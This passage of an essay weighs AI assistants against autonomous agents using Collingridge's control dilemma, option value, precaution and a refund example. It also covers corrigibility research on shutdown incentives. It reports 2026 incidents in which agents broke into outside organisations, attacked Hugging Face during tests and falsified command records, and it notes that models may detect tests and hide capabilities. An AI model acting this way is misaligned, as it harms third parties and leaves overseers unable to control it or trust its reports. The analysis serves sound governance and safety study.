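| 0.5 | 22% | 15% |
| 1 | 67% | 56% |

How much people need to know about the harm from agents before holding them back depends heavily on how well that harm could be corrected later. If it could never be corrected, a chance of about one in seven that agents would prove bad would be enough to justify holding them back. If correction always worked, agents would have to be twice as likely to prove bad as good.

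This explains much of the disagreement with Thierer. Someone who trusts courts, recalls and customers to correct most mistakes will put *q* close to 1, and can reasonably favour agents even while expecting them to disappoint half the time. *q* will be much lower for someone who thinks companies will soon have nobody left to do the work by hand. The two could agree on how often agents misbehave and still recommend opposite policies.

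The result is just as sensitive to the size of the disaster. With *q* at 0.5 and no later switch, changing the disaster's value from −200 to −50 raises the threshold from 22 to 38 per cent, and changing it to −2,000 lowers the threshold to under 4 per cent. People who worry about extinction would therefore use different values from people who worry about refunds.

Displacement can also change the result. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that holding agents back merely leaves the field to careless developers, whose mistakes nobody can correct. With the same *q* of 0.5 for careful developers and no later switch, the threshold rises from 22 to 29 per cent. If the chance is one in two, the threshold rises to 67 per cent, because steering then often causes the worst version of what it was meant to prevent. Anyone who favours assistants-first needs a fairly good answer to this objection.

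The example also favors assistants by giving them a fixed value of 60. Their effects on skill and on young people's jobs are uncertain too, and if those effects turned out worse, the threshold would rise.

It makes more sense to apply the table to one use at a time than to AI as a whole. If a shop can recover nearly every wrong refund, *q* for refunds is close to 1, and the shop would need strong evidence against agents to justify not using them. If an agent could erase the only copy of the shop's accounts, *q* is near 0, and modest doubt is enough to justify not using one. The shop could reasonably use an agent for refunds and require approval for work on its accounts.

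### When nobody can supply the probabilities

Collingridge would have rejected this exercise. Genus and Stirling report that he criticised "Bayesian" methods, which express uncertainty as probabilities and combine them into a single result. He thought such methods hide ignorance. If people do not know what could happen, they have no grounds for putting *p* at 15 per cent or any other figure.

Collingridge blamed a view he called justificationism, which holds that a decision is rational only if the people making it can fully justify it. That standard gives decision-makers a strong reason to produce a number and play down how little evidence supports it. Horner, who applies Collingridge's ideas to computer ethics, adds that we can have full information only about the past. He concludes that a calculus of utilities, a sum of good and bad outcomes of the kind above, is bound to fail for large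 technologies such as a national health information system.

Horner sees the same problem with values. People disagree about them and change their minds, and anyone who defends a value by appealing to a deeper principle must then defend that principle. In the example, nobody could arrive at −200 without first deciding how many saved afternoons make up for a generation of programmers who cannot read their own code.

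One common way to set *p* is to treat every possibility as equally likely when there is no reason to think one more likely than another. If the two possibilities are that agents prove good or prove bad, *p* is 50 per cent. Someone else might list three, in which agents prove good, cause accidents, or erode people's skills, and this makes *p* 67 per cent. With *q* at 1 and *r* at 0.5, that change switches the recommendation from agents to assistants, even though nobody has learned anything new.

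*What are the odds?* (2025), a paper on the risk that AI destroys humanity, criticises a published calculation because its answer depends on how it divides up the problem. The calculation has four layers of protection, two of which are alignment and oversight. If each has a 50 per cent chance of working when the previous ones have failed, the chance that all four fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 per cent. But the paper argues that alignment is itself a way of overseeing an AI, so when alignment fails, part of oversight has failed too. A lack of information then no longer justifies giving the rest of oversight a 50 per cent chance of working.

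The objection succeeds against anyone who claims to know *p*. It is less damaging to the thresholds, because people can use them without knowing *p* to see how confident someone would have to be to favour an option. If correction is impossible but a later switch is possible, a person would have to be at least 91 per cent confident that agents will prove good to favour agents-first. People can judge that too confident without having a figure of their own.

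However, ignorance affects the list of outcomes as well as their chances. If General Motors had drawn up such a table for leaded petrol in 1923, it might have included poisoned factory workers and perhaps dust in busy streets, but it would not have included lower IQ in children. A table for agents in 2026 probably has a similar gap, and estimating *p* more carefully will not fill it.

People can do more to investigate *q* than the other two chances in the example. A shop can switch its agent off for a day and see whether the staff cope. The owner learns how well the shop could do without the agent if an unforeseen harm occurred, but learns nothing about such harms themselves.

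### Precaution and option value

The precautionary principle is a way to decide without *p*. *5.2 Managing Uncertainty and Ignorance*, Hillerbrand's lecture for engineering students, gives a simple version in which people should act to avoid a possible harm of uncertain size even when they do not know how likely it is. A much stronger version forbids an activity until its promoters prove it safe. In the example, the strong version leads to assistants-first for any *p* above zero. Comparing only the worst outcomes, 60 and −200, leads to the same choice.

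Comparing worst cases only works if the worst outcomes are all on one side. Winter and Bullock point out that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so holding it back could be catastrophic too. If that outcome belongs in the table, the comparison no longer gives an answer. They also describe a milder version, endorsed by the EU, that weighs the costs of regulating against the costs of failing to regulate. This version is more reasonable, but it requires at least a rough idea of how likely those costs are, which raises the difficulty with *p* again.

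Winter and Bullock start by observing that new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run. That is a fair reason not to ban AI, but it doesn't help us choose between assistants and agents, since both are new technologies. The choice can still matter even if AI does more good than harm, just as drivers would have been better off without lead in petrol even though cars have done a great deal of good.

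Option value is a different idea, which *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) applied to decisions about developing natural areas. A government that floods a valley for a reservoir cannot get the valley back, but if it waits and learns that the valley is worth little, it can still build. Keeping that choice open has value even to people who do not mind taking risks. The OECD defines this quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

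In the example, the quasi-option value is the extra term 30*r*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 20 per cent and *q* and *r* are both 0.5, agents-first is worth 64 and assistants-first without a later switch is worth 60. The chance to learn and switch adds 12 to assistants-first, making it the better choice at 72. The ranking changes because waiting might teach people something, not because anyone has become more pessimistic about agents.

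The argument depends on where the learning comes from. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, note that the 1974 paper assumed independent learning, meaning that information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. Biologists can study a valley without flooding it, but people learn much of what they know about agents by using them. If everyone stopped using them, *r* might fall close to zero and most of the value of waiting would disappear. Thierer's point about learning is correct here.

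Option value therefore supports restrained use of agents but gives little reason to avoid them altogether. One way to restrain use is through the AI Act's regulatory sandboxes, where developers test a system under official supervision and the authority can suspend the test if serious risks appear. A few months of testing could reveal a good deal about wrong refunds, but hardly anything about how ten years of delegation affects people's skills.

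The idea can also count against early rules. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy may be irreversible too, such as when people buy equipment that has only one use. Winter and Bullock want governments to keep their options open by avoiding heavy regulation for now, while spending almost without limit on the ability to regulate later. They would require companies to report on their models and allow audits, and would protect whistleblowers. They warn that building this ability takes years, so governments that start only when the danger is obvious will probably be too late.

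In the example's terms, Winter and Bullock are trying to raise *q*, whereas restrained use depends on *r*. If their programme raised *q* from 0.5 to 0.75, agents-first would rise from 64 to 76 and overtake assistants-first at 72. No one knows whether it could do that much. But reporting and audits are useful whichever direction a country takes, so there is a strong case for starting them before the choice between assistants and agents is settled.

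The three approaches disagree about agents in general, but much less about actions that nobody can undo. Precaution would keep an agent from erasing the only copy of a company's records. Option value gives a reason to wait because the loss would be permanent. Thierer lists irreversibility among the grounds for strict control, though he might not think one lost database justifies a law. Agents have already done things they were not allowed to do, and a rule requiring a person's approval for irreversible actions is easy to lift if it proves unnecessary. Present knowledge is therefore enough to justify that rule, but not to justify holding agents back from work whose mistakes people can see and reverse.

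## Choosing so that mistakes can be corrected

A rule that a person must approve irreversible actions requires knowing whether people could recover from an agent's mistakes, but not how often agents make them. Collingridge's remedy for the dilemma of control uses the same idea. He thought people could seldom predict what a new technology would do, but could often tell which choice would be easier to correct.

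### What makes a decision easy to correct

Collingridge called such a decision corrigible. By the definition Croy quotes, people can discover a mistake in it quickly and cheaply, and the mistake does only minor damage, which they can repair just as quickly and cheaply. If the shop caps its agent's refunds at $50, that decision is corrigible because the owner can find wrong payments in the weekly accounts and lower the cap the same afternoon.

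He also wanted decisions with a low control cost, meaning that the remedy is cheap. People often cannot know that cost in advance. Genus and Stirling report that in such cases he preferred options with low fixed costs, because people lose less if they have to abandon them. A shop that rents an agent by the month can drop it more easily than one that has paid for its own system.

A flexible decision leaves other options open. Collingridge favoured many small units over a few large ones that need special infrastructure, though small units usually lose some economies of scale. A choice is insensitive to error when people can quickly find and fix a mistake, and when the wrong option costs little more than the right one. For example, choosing between two similar chat assistants is insensitive to error, whereas dismissing all the staff who know how to issue refunds is highly sensitive to it.

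A simple sum shows how these qualities work together. Let a mistaken decision do *h* of damage a day. People take *d* days to notice it and *r* days to put it right, and the remedy costs *c*. The whole mistake then costs

*h*(*d* + *r*) + *c*

Suppose the shop's agent sends 600 refunds a day and 1 per cent of them are wrong, at $40 each, so the shop loses $240 a day. If the owner checks the accounts every four weeks, takes two days to fix the fault and spends $1,000 doing so, the mistake can cost $8,200. Checking every week reduces that to $3,160. This cuts the loss by more than half without making the agent more accurate or requiring the owner to predict the fault.

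Collingridge went further and claimed that people can judge a system's flexibility without knowing how it will interact with the world. Croy doubts this. In 1908 nobody could have said what it would cost to monitor cars for air pollution, because people lacked both the foresight and the instruments. The same problem applies to *d* in the sum. A weekly check finds wrong refunds because the owner knows to look for them, but it would not show that the staff were forgetting how the payment system works.

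Croy also asks how much correctability to aim for. Collingridge admitted that it is usually expensive, and a developer cannot spend everything on finding errors that may turn out to be rare or trivial. Croy adds that every decision closes some options and opens others, so people need more *useful* options, which they can't recognise without predicting something.

These are good objections to treating the criteria as a complete method. They matter less for a shop that can list several likely mistakes and time how long it takes to recover from each. Croy himself takes a moderate position. He thinks that when people know very little, they should pursue varied designs and make sure some are easy to correct.

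### Small steps and open criticism

Someone has to look for mistakes before they can be corrected. Popper held that science advances when people expose conjectures to tests that could refute them. Genus and Stirling see a close parallel in Collingridge's view of technology, in which a design improves when people outside the project are free to find fault with it.

Collingridge took the rest of his method from Lindblom. Lindblom described incrementalism in 1959 as making fairly small changes to what already exists, which may add up to a large change, while the people likely to be affected keep adjusting to one another. This adjustment prevents the worst mistakes of central planning. In 1992 Collingridge wrote that learning by trial and error requires coordination between interest groups that share power, "each having a veto". He thought people should avoid decisions they cannot take in small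 steps.

A company that gives its agents a little more freedom every month is taking small steps, but Lindblom would also have wanted its staff and customers to be able to veto them. The organisations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into in 2026 had no say in the tests. Genus and Stirling complain that Collingridge never explained how to decide in advance who is affected, or how people with little power could make their objections count. This gap is serious for agents because they can harm organisations that have never dealt with the company running them.

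### Two meanings of "corrigible"

AI researchers also apply the word "corrigible" to AI systems. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible system as one that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though rational agents have default incentives to resist being shut down or having their preferences changed.

The incentive can arise without anyone intending it. Imagine an agent that gets one point for each refund it sends and expects to send 600 today. If someone switches it off this morning, it gets nothing, so it would score higher by keeping people away from the switch. Its designer might make it indifferent by offering 600 points for being switched off. But if it comes to expect 700 refunds, it does better by preventing shutdown, and if it comes to expect 500, it does better by provoking someone into switching it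 off. The compensation must therefore always equal the score the agent expects from staying on. This approach is called utility indifference. According to *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), it removes some of the incentives around shutdown but does not ensure that the agent is honest or that any new agents it creates inherit the same behaviour.

Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that shuts down safely when someone presses a button, neither prevents nor causes the button press, and passes this behaviour on to any systems it creates. They concluded that nobody had demonstrated a design that met all these requirements, and left the problem "wide-open".

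One later answer is to make the agent unsure of what people want. Suppose an agent trying to serve its user thinks a refund has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to that person and a 20 per cent chance of costing 20. Sending it at once is worth 4 on average (8 − 4). If the user can block bad refunds, waiting is worth 8, so the agent prefers that the user keep a working off-switch. An agent certain that the refund was good would gain nothing by waiting. This result comes from a 2017 paper, *The Off-Switch Game*. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that it assumes an agent already trying to serve a human's interests, which is itself a hard open problem.

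*Corrigibility Transformation* offers a method that could apply to any goal, and extends it to agents that create other agents. The paper claims that the method meets most of the 2015 requirements. *Core Safety Values* instead ranks five aims in strict order, placing deference to people and their access to the off-switch above the task. A developer would still have to show that a trained language model behaves as the mathematics describes.

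Researchers also disagree about what the agent should do. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the requirement depend on circumstances and drops the rule against causing a shutdown. An agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to stop it.

The decision to adopt an AI system can be hard to reverse even if the system is corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. Leaded petrol was a passive product, but people still found it very hard to give up. Similarly, being able to stop an agent instantly is not much help to a shop that no longer has anyone else to do the work.

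But a system that resists correction makes the decision to use it much harder to reverse. MIRI's *Corrigibility in AI systems*, a research proposal from the institute where Soares worked, warns that people may find it difficult to shut down or modify a highly advanced autonomous system without its cooperation. In the sum above, resistance would raise *r* and *c*, and concealment would raise *d*. If the shop's agent edited its records so that the owner took 90 days instead of seven to notice the wrong refunds, the cost would rise from $3,160 to $23,080. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence of concealment than of resistance to shutdown, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of the commands they ran.

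*The Law of Stop* (2026) concludes that safeguards should not depend on the agent's cooperation. It recommends gates and permissions that limit what a system can do before anyone needs to stop it, along with outside controls. A bank that refuses payments above the shop's cap is one such outside control.

Correction also depends on what the people in charge do after a system stops. *The Law of Stop* discusses Vincent Conitzer's scheme for advanced AI that shuts itself down, and points out that the guarantee assumes developers would then "immediately stop creating stronger AI". In July 2026, OpenAI's staff restarted the hacking tests within days of an outage the agents had caused. They might have been just as quick to restart an agent that had shut itself down.

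### Comparing three courses

A third option combines assistants-first and agents-first. Companies would keep assistants for most work, let agents act alone where people can see and reverse the mistakes, and give agents more to do as the evidence improves. The table applies Collingridge's criteria to all three options.

| Criterion | Assistants-first | Agents-first | Mixed course |
|---|---|---|---|
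| Quick discovery of mistakes | Wrong answers may show soon, lost skills do not | Wrong payments show soon, hidden intrusions may not | Staff and agents do the same work, so people can compare them |
| Low control cost | Low for a default setting, higher for a law | Low at first, high once the staff have gone | Low, but companies pay to keep two ways of working |
| Other options kept open | Agents remain available, but people learn less about them | Going back to assistants gets harder | Both remain in use |
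| Small loss if the choice is wrong | Gives up whatever agents do better | Ranges from a wrong refund to lost records | Limited in both directions |

Assistants-first does worse here than its supporters might expect. Its typical harms develop slowly, so people would discover them late. It is also sensitive to error if agents turn out well, as they did on students' coding tasks in Chen and colleagues' trial. It does best at keeping options open, provided somebody is still testing agents.

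An advantage of the agents-first approach is that agents' ordinary errors often show up quickly. Its weakness is that a company usually saves money by dismissing the people it would need if it reversed the decision.

The mixed course can keep those people while using little staff time. If the shop's staff handle one refund in ten by hand, they do 60 a day, which takes two hours at two minutes each. The owner can then compare their error rate with the agent's, and a few people still remember how to do the job.

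However, nearly all the prominent agents run on three families of models, so an assistant and an agent in the same company may well share a fault. To be flexible, the company would need a second supplier or staff who can work without AI. Almost any company could also claim to be "mixed" already, so the label means little unless the company decides beforehand which results would make it take permissions away.

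### Widening autonomy in stages

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, whose lead writers included Casper and Mindermann (2026), had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Several could serve as stages, including least privilege (an agent gets only the access its task needs), validated deployment, interruptibility and human oversight. Casper and Mindermann admit that some of the practices are much better established than others, and that managing many agents together is still a research problem.

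The shop could first have its agent draft refunds for the staff to send. If the drafts were good, the agent could send refunds of up to $20 itself, then up to $100. At each stage, the owner would learn how often the agent makes ordinary mistakes with refunds of that size. The owner could undo a stage by lowering the limit, as long as someone was available to handle the larger refunds.

The owner learns very little about rare disasters from small stages. If an agent completes *n* independent actions without a certain failure, the owner can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. At 30 refunds a day, the agent handles 900 in a month, so even if none of them fail, the true rate could still be as high as one in 300. To be equally confident that the failure happens less than once in 100,000 refunds, the owner would need about 300,000 refunds without one. That would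 take 27 years at 30 a day, or 500 days if the agent handled all 600 daily refunds.

A thousand shops that pooled their records could collect enough of them in ten days, even at 30 refunds each. This is a strong argument for reporting incidents to a common body, which Casper and Mindermann also want for serious cyber incidents involving AI. But the developer may update the model before the ten days are up, and then the count has to start again. The shops' results may also not be independent, since a single bad update could make all thousand agents fail at once.

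Staged release makes sense for assistants as well as agents. Casper and Mindermann recommend real-world trials of AI's effects on mental health, with a cautious, graduated rollout as in clinical trials. Many of those effects come from ordinary conversation with an assistant.

### Release as a way of learning

A developer can test a product for months without finding out what a million customers will do with it. The developer learns this by releasing it, and if the product runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can change or withdraw it when something goes wrong. Customers who have reorganised their work around the product will object, so early releases to a few customers are the easiest to correct.

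Releasing a model can be a corrigible decision when a company offers it as a service and an incorrigible one when the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers set by training, for anyone to download and run. Casper and Mindermann describe the spread of risk from published weights as international and irreversible, and the safeguards as relatively easy to remove. Publication helps research, and outsiders can find faults that the developer missed, but the developer cannot remove those faults from copies it does not control.

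Casper and Mindermann estimate that downloadable models trail the leading closed ones by three to twelve months, depending on the capability. If a careful developer discovers a dangerous ability through a limited release, it may have less than a year before anyone can download a model with a similar one. That is enough time to fix a particular flaw in widely used software, but probably not to pass a law.

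### Outside evaluators and a slower pace

Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the call and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment.

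Embedded evaluators could discover problems that a company's staff see but do not report. METR's investigators arrived at OpenAI only after the attack on Hugging Face. An evaluator already working there in May might have asked why agents were leaving messages in a package store, and might have raised the question with someone who had the authority to stop the tests. For this to work, evaluators would need to be free to choose what they examine and to publish what they find.

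The arrangement is very easy to undo, since a company can stop inviting the evaluators. Low control cost helps whoever has control, which here is the company being evaluated. Collingridge wanted power to be shared among the affected parties, which suggests that somebody else, perhaps a regulator or the company's insurers, should have to agree before an evaluator leaves.

A slower pace gives the effects of existing models more time to appear before the next ones arrive, and developers can reverse it by resuming work, as OpenAI did after its pauses. But someone has to use that time to study the effects, just as the biologists who stopped combining DNA in the 1970s used their moratorium to assess the danger. Pausing training without studying how customers use agents would delay the harm without making it easier to correct. It would also slow both assistants and agents.

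### Paying for alternatives

Croy's argument for variety gives even people who think agents are more likely to succeed a reason to fund designs that do not act, such as Bengio's Scientist AI. The research would show how useful a predictor without goals can be, both to scientists and as a check on agents. If the results were poor, funders could stop paying and would have lost little besides the money.

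Scale complicates this, because LawZero hopes that someone will eventually pay for a training run as large and inflexible as those behind the leading models. Genus and Stirling infer from Collingridge's views that governments should create and preserve alternatives rather than use subsidies or tax allowances to favour a chosen technology. Several modest grants to competing designs would fit that advice better than one large grant to any of them, at least until the smaller projects have produced results to compare.

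### Parson's proposals

Taking small steps works only if people can safely wait for the result of each one. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* considers what to do when serious harm might occur before the results are known.

Parson would open risk assessment to more speculative questions, such as how people might want to use a new capability. Assessors would map the ways harm could arise and set some bounds on it, without claiming to have proved anything. In 2023, they could have asked whether programmers would keep reading an agent's requests for approval after the first hundred. Asking would have taken very little effort, and a wrong guess would have been easy to discard. He worries that worst cases could dominate such exercises, and wants participants to state their uncertainty, in numbers if possible.

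He would also accept earlier and greater control than the evidence strictly supports, including limits on research and on particular uses. His example is a gene-editing kit that cost about $200 when he wrote and that enthusiasts hoped thousands of hobbyists would use at home. He thinks society must either intervene before a capability becomes that widespread or give up and hope for the best. Agents that anyone can download present much the same choice.

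Because early controls will often be wrong, Parson wants regulators to be able to tighten, loosen or redraw them as people learn more, and he would delegate more of that power to technically competent bodies. For example, a legislature might require human approval for an agent's large payments and let an agency set the threshold. If two years of records showed few serious errors, the agency could raise it without a new law, though it would have to allow some use of agents to get those records. This partly addresses the worry that early AI rules would outlast the reasons for them.

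Parson acknowledges that companies would need ways to appeal and that power would shift from elected legislators to unelected experts. Collingridge distrusted experts and would probably have been uneasy about this. An agency for AI would have to recruit many of its experts from the companies it regulated, and a few experts could come to dominate it, as Kehoe dominated research on lead. Collingridge suggested expecting experts to disagree and letting them argue openly for different policies, as long as they kept to scientific standards. An agency could hold such arguments in public before it changed a threshold, though this would slow it down.

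### Where the remedy is weakest

Some harms cannot be corrected. Nobody can restore the only copy of a company's accounts after an agent has erased it, or recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Collingridge's advice to avoid decisions that people cannot take in small steps works when they have a safe alternative, but it is less useful when every option involves a permanent loss. For example, if an agent could find a treatment a year sooner, choosing not to use it would also cause a permanent loss, because patients would die during that year.

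A series of reversible steps can lead to an irreversible result. A company may give its agents slightly more to do every month, and each change could be reversed within a day. After five years, it may have no one who can read its code. Lindblom valued small steps partly because they can add up to a large change, but that change may be one people would have rejected if it had been proposed all at once. The company therefore has to test from time to time whether it could still undo all the steps together.

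A trial can itself cause harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test meant to measure how dangerous they were. Parson's particle colliders are the extreme case, because nobody can run a small trial of an event that would destroy the Earth. For agents, a sealed environment makes a test safer but less realistic. Casper and Mindermann warn that models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and may then hide what they can do. A harmless result in a sealed test is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems, while a realistic test exposes outsiders to the danger. Fixed permissions outside the agent's control reduce this problem but don't eliminate it.

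Some knowledge comes only from using agents for a long time, but long use also entrenches them. Probably the best anyone can do is keep some companies, courses and teams working with assistants, or without AI, so that there is something to compare agents with and return to. These groups may fall behind their competitors, and Collingridge does not say who should compensate them.

AI may also shorten the time available for correction. Suppose the loss of a skill takes three years to become visible and a new generation of models comes out every six months. Six generations will have arrived before anyone notices the loss. If AI doubles the speed of research, twelve will have arrived, because people do not lose skills, train replacements or pass laws any faster. Anthropic estimates that Claude leads a rising share of its AI research, which suggests that this worry is more than theoretical, though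 the share does not measure speed. Casper and Mindermann add that developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, so the people in charge may struggle to understand and check that oversight. This would lengthen *d* at a time when it needs to be short.

Urgency is the difficulty that Genus and Stirling concede most openly. They admit that problems such as climate change, which seem to demand fast and sweeping change, raise serious questions about Collingridge's incrementalism. They suggest that small changes may sometimes combine into a transformation, "but the tension still remains". Croy similarly thinks that in races to reach the Moon, cure AIDS or be first in a market, it can be at least as reasonable to proceed less flexibly.

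People on opposite sides of the AI debate appeal to urgency. Some want agents quickly because they might help to cure diseases, or because another country might build them first. Others want to restrict agents quickly because of the harm they might do. Collingridge's method suits neither group very well. If a government had to remove agents from every hospital network within a week, it could not do so by lowering one limit at a time. But it would have a much better chance of succeeding if the hospitals had kept staff who could do the agents' work and had never given the agents permissions that people could not revoke.
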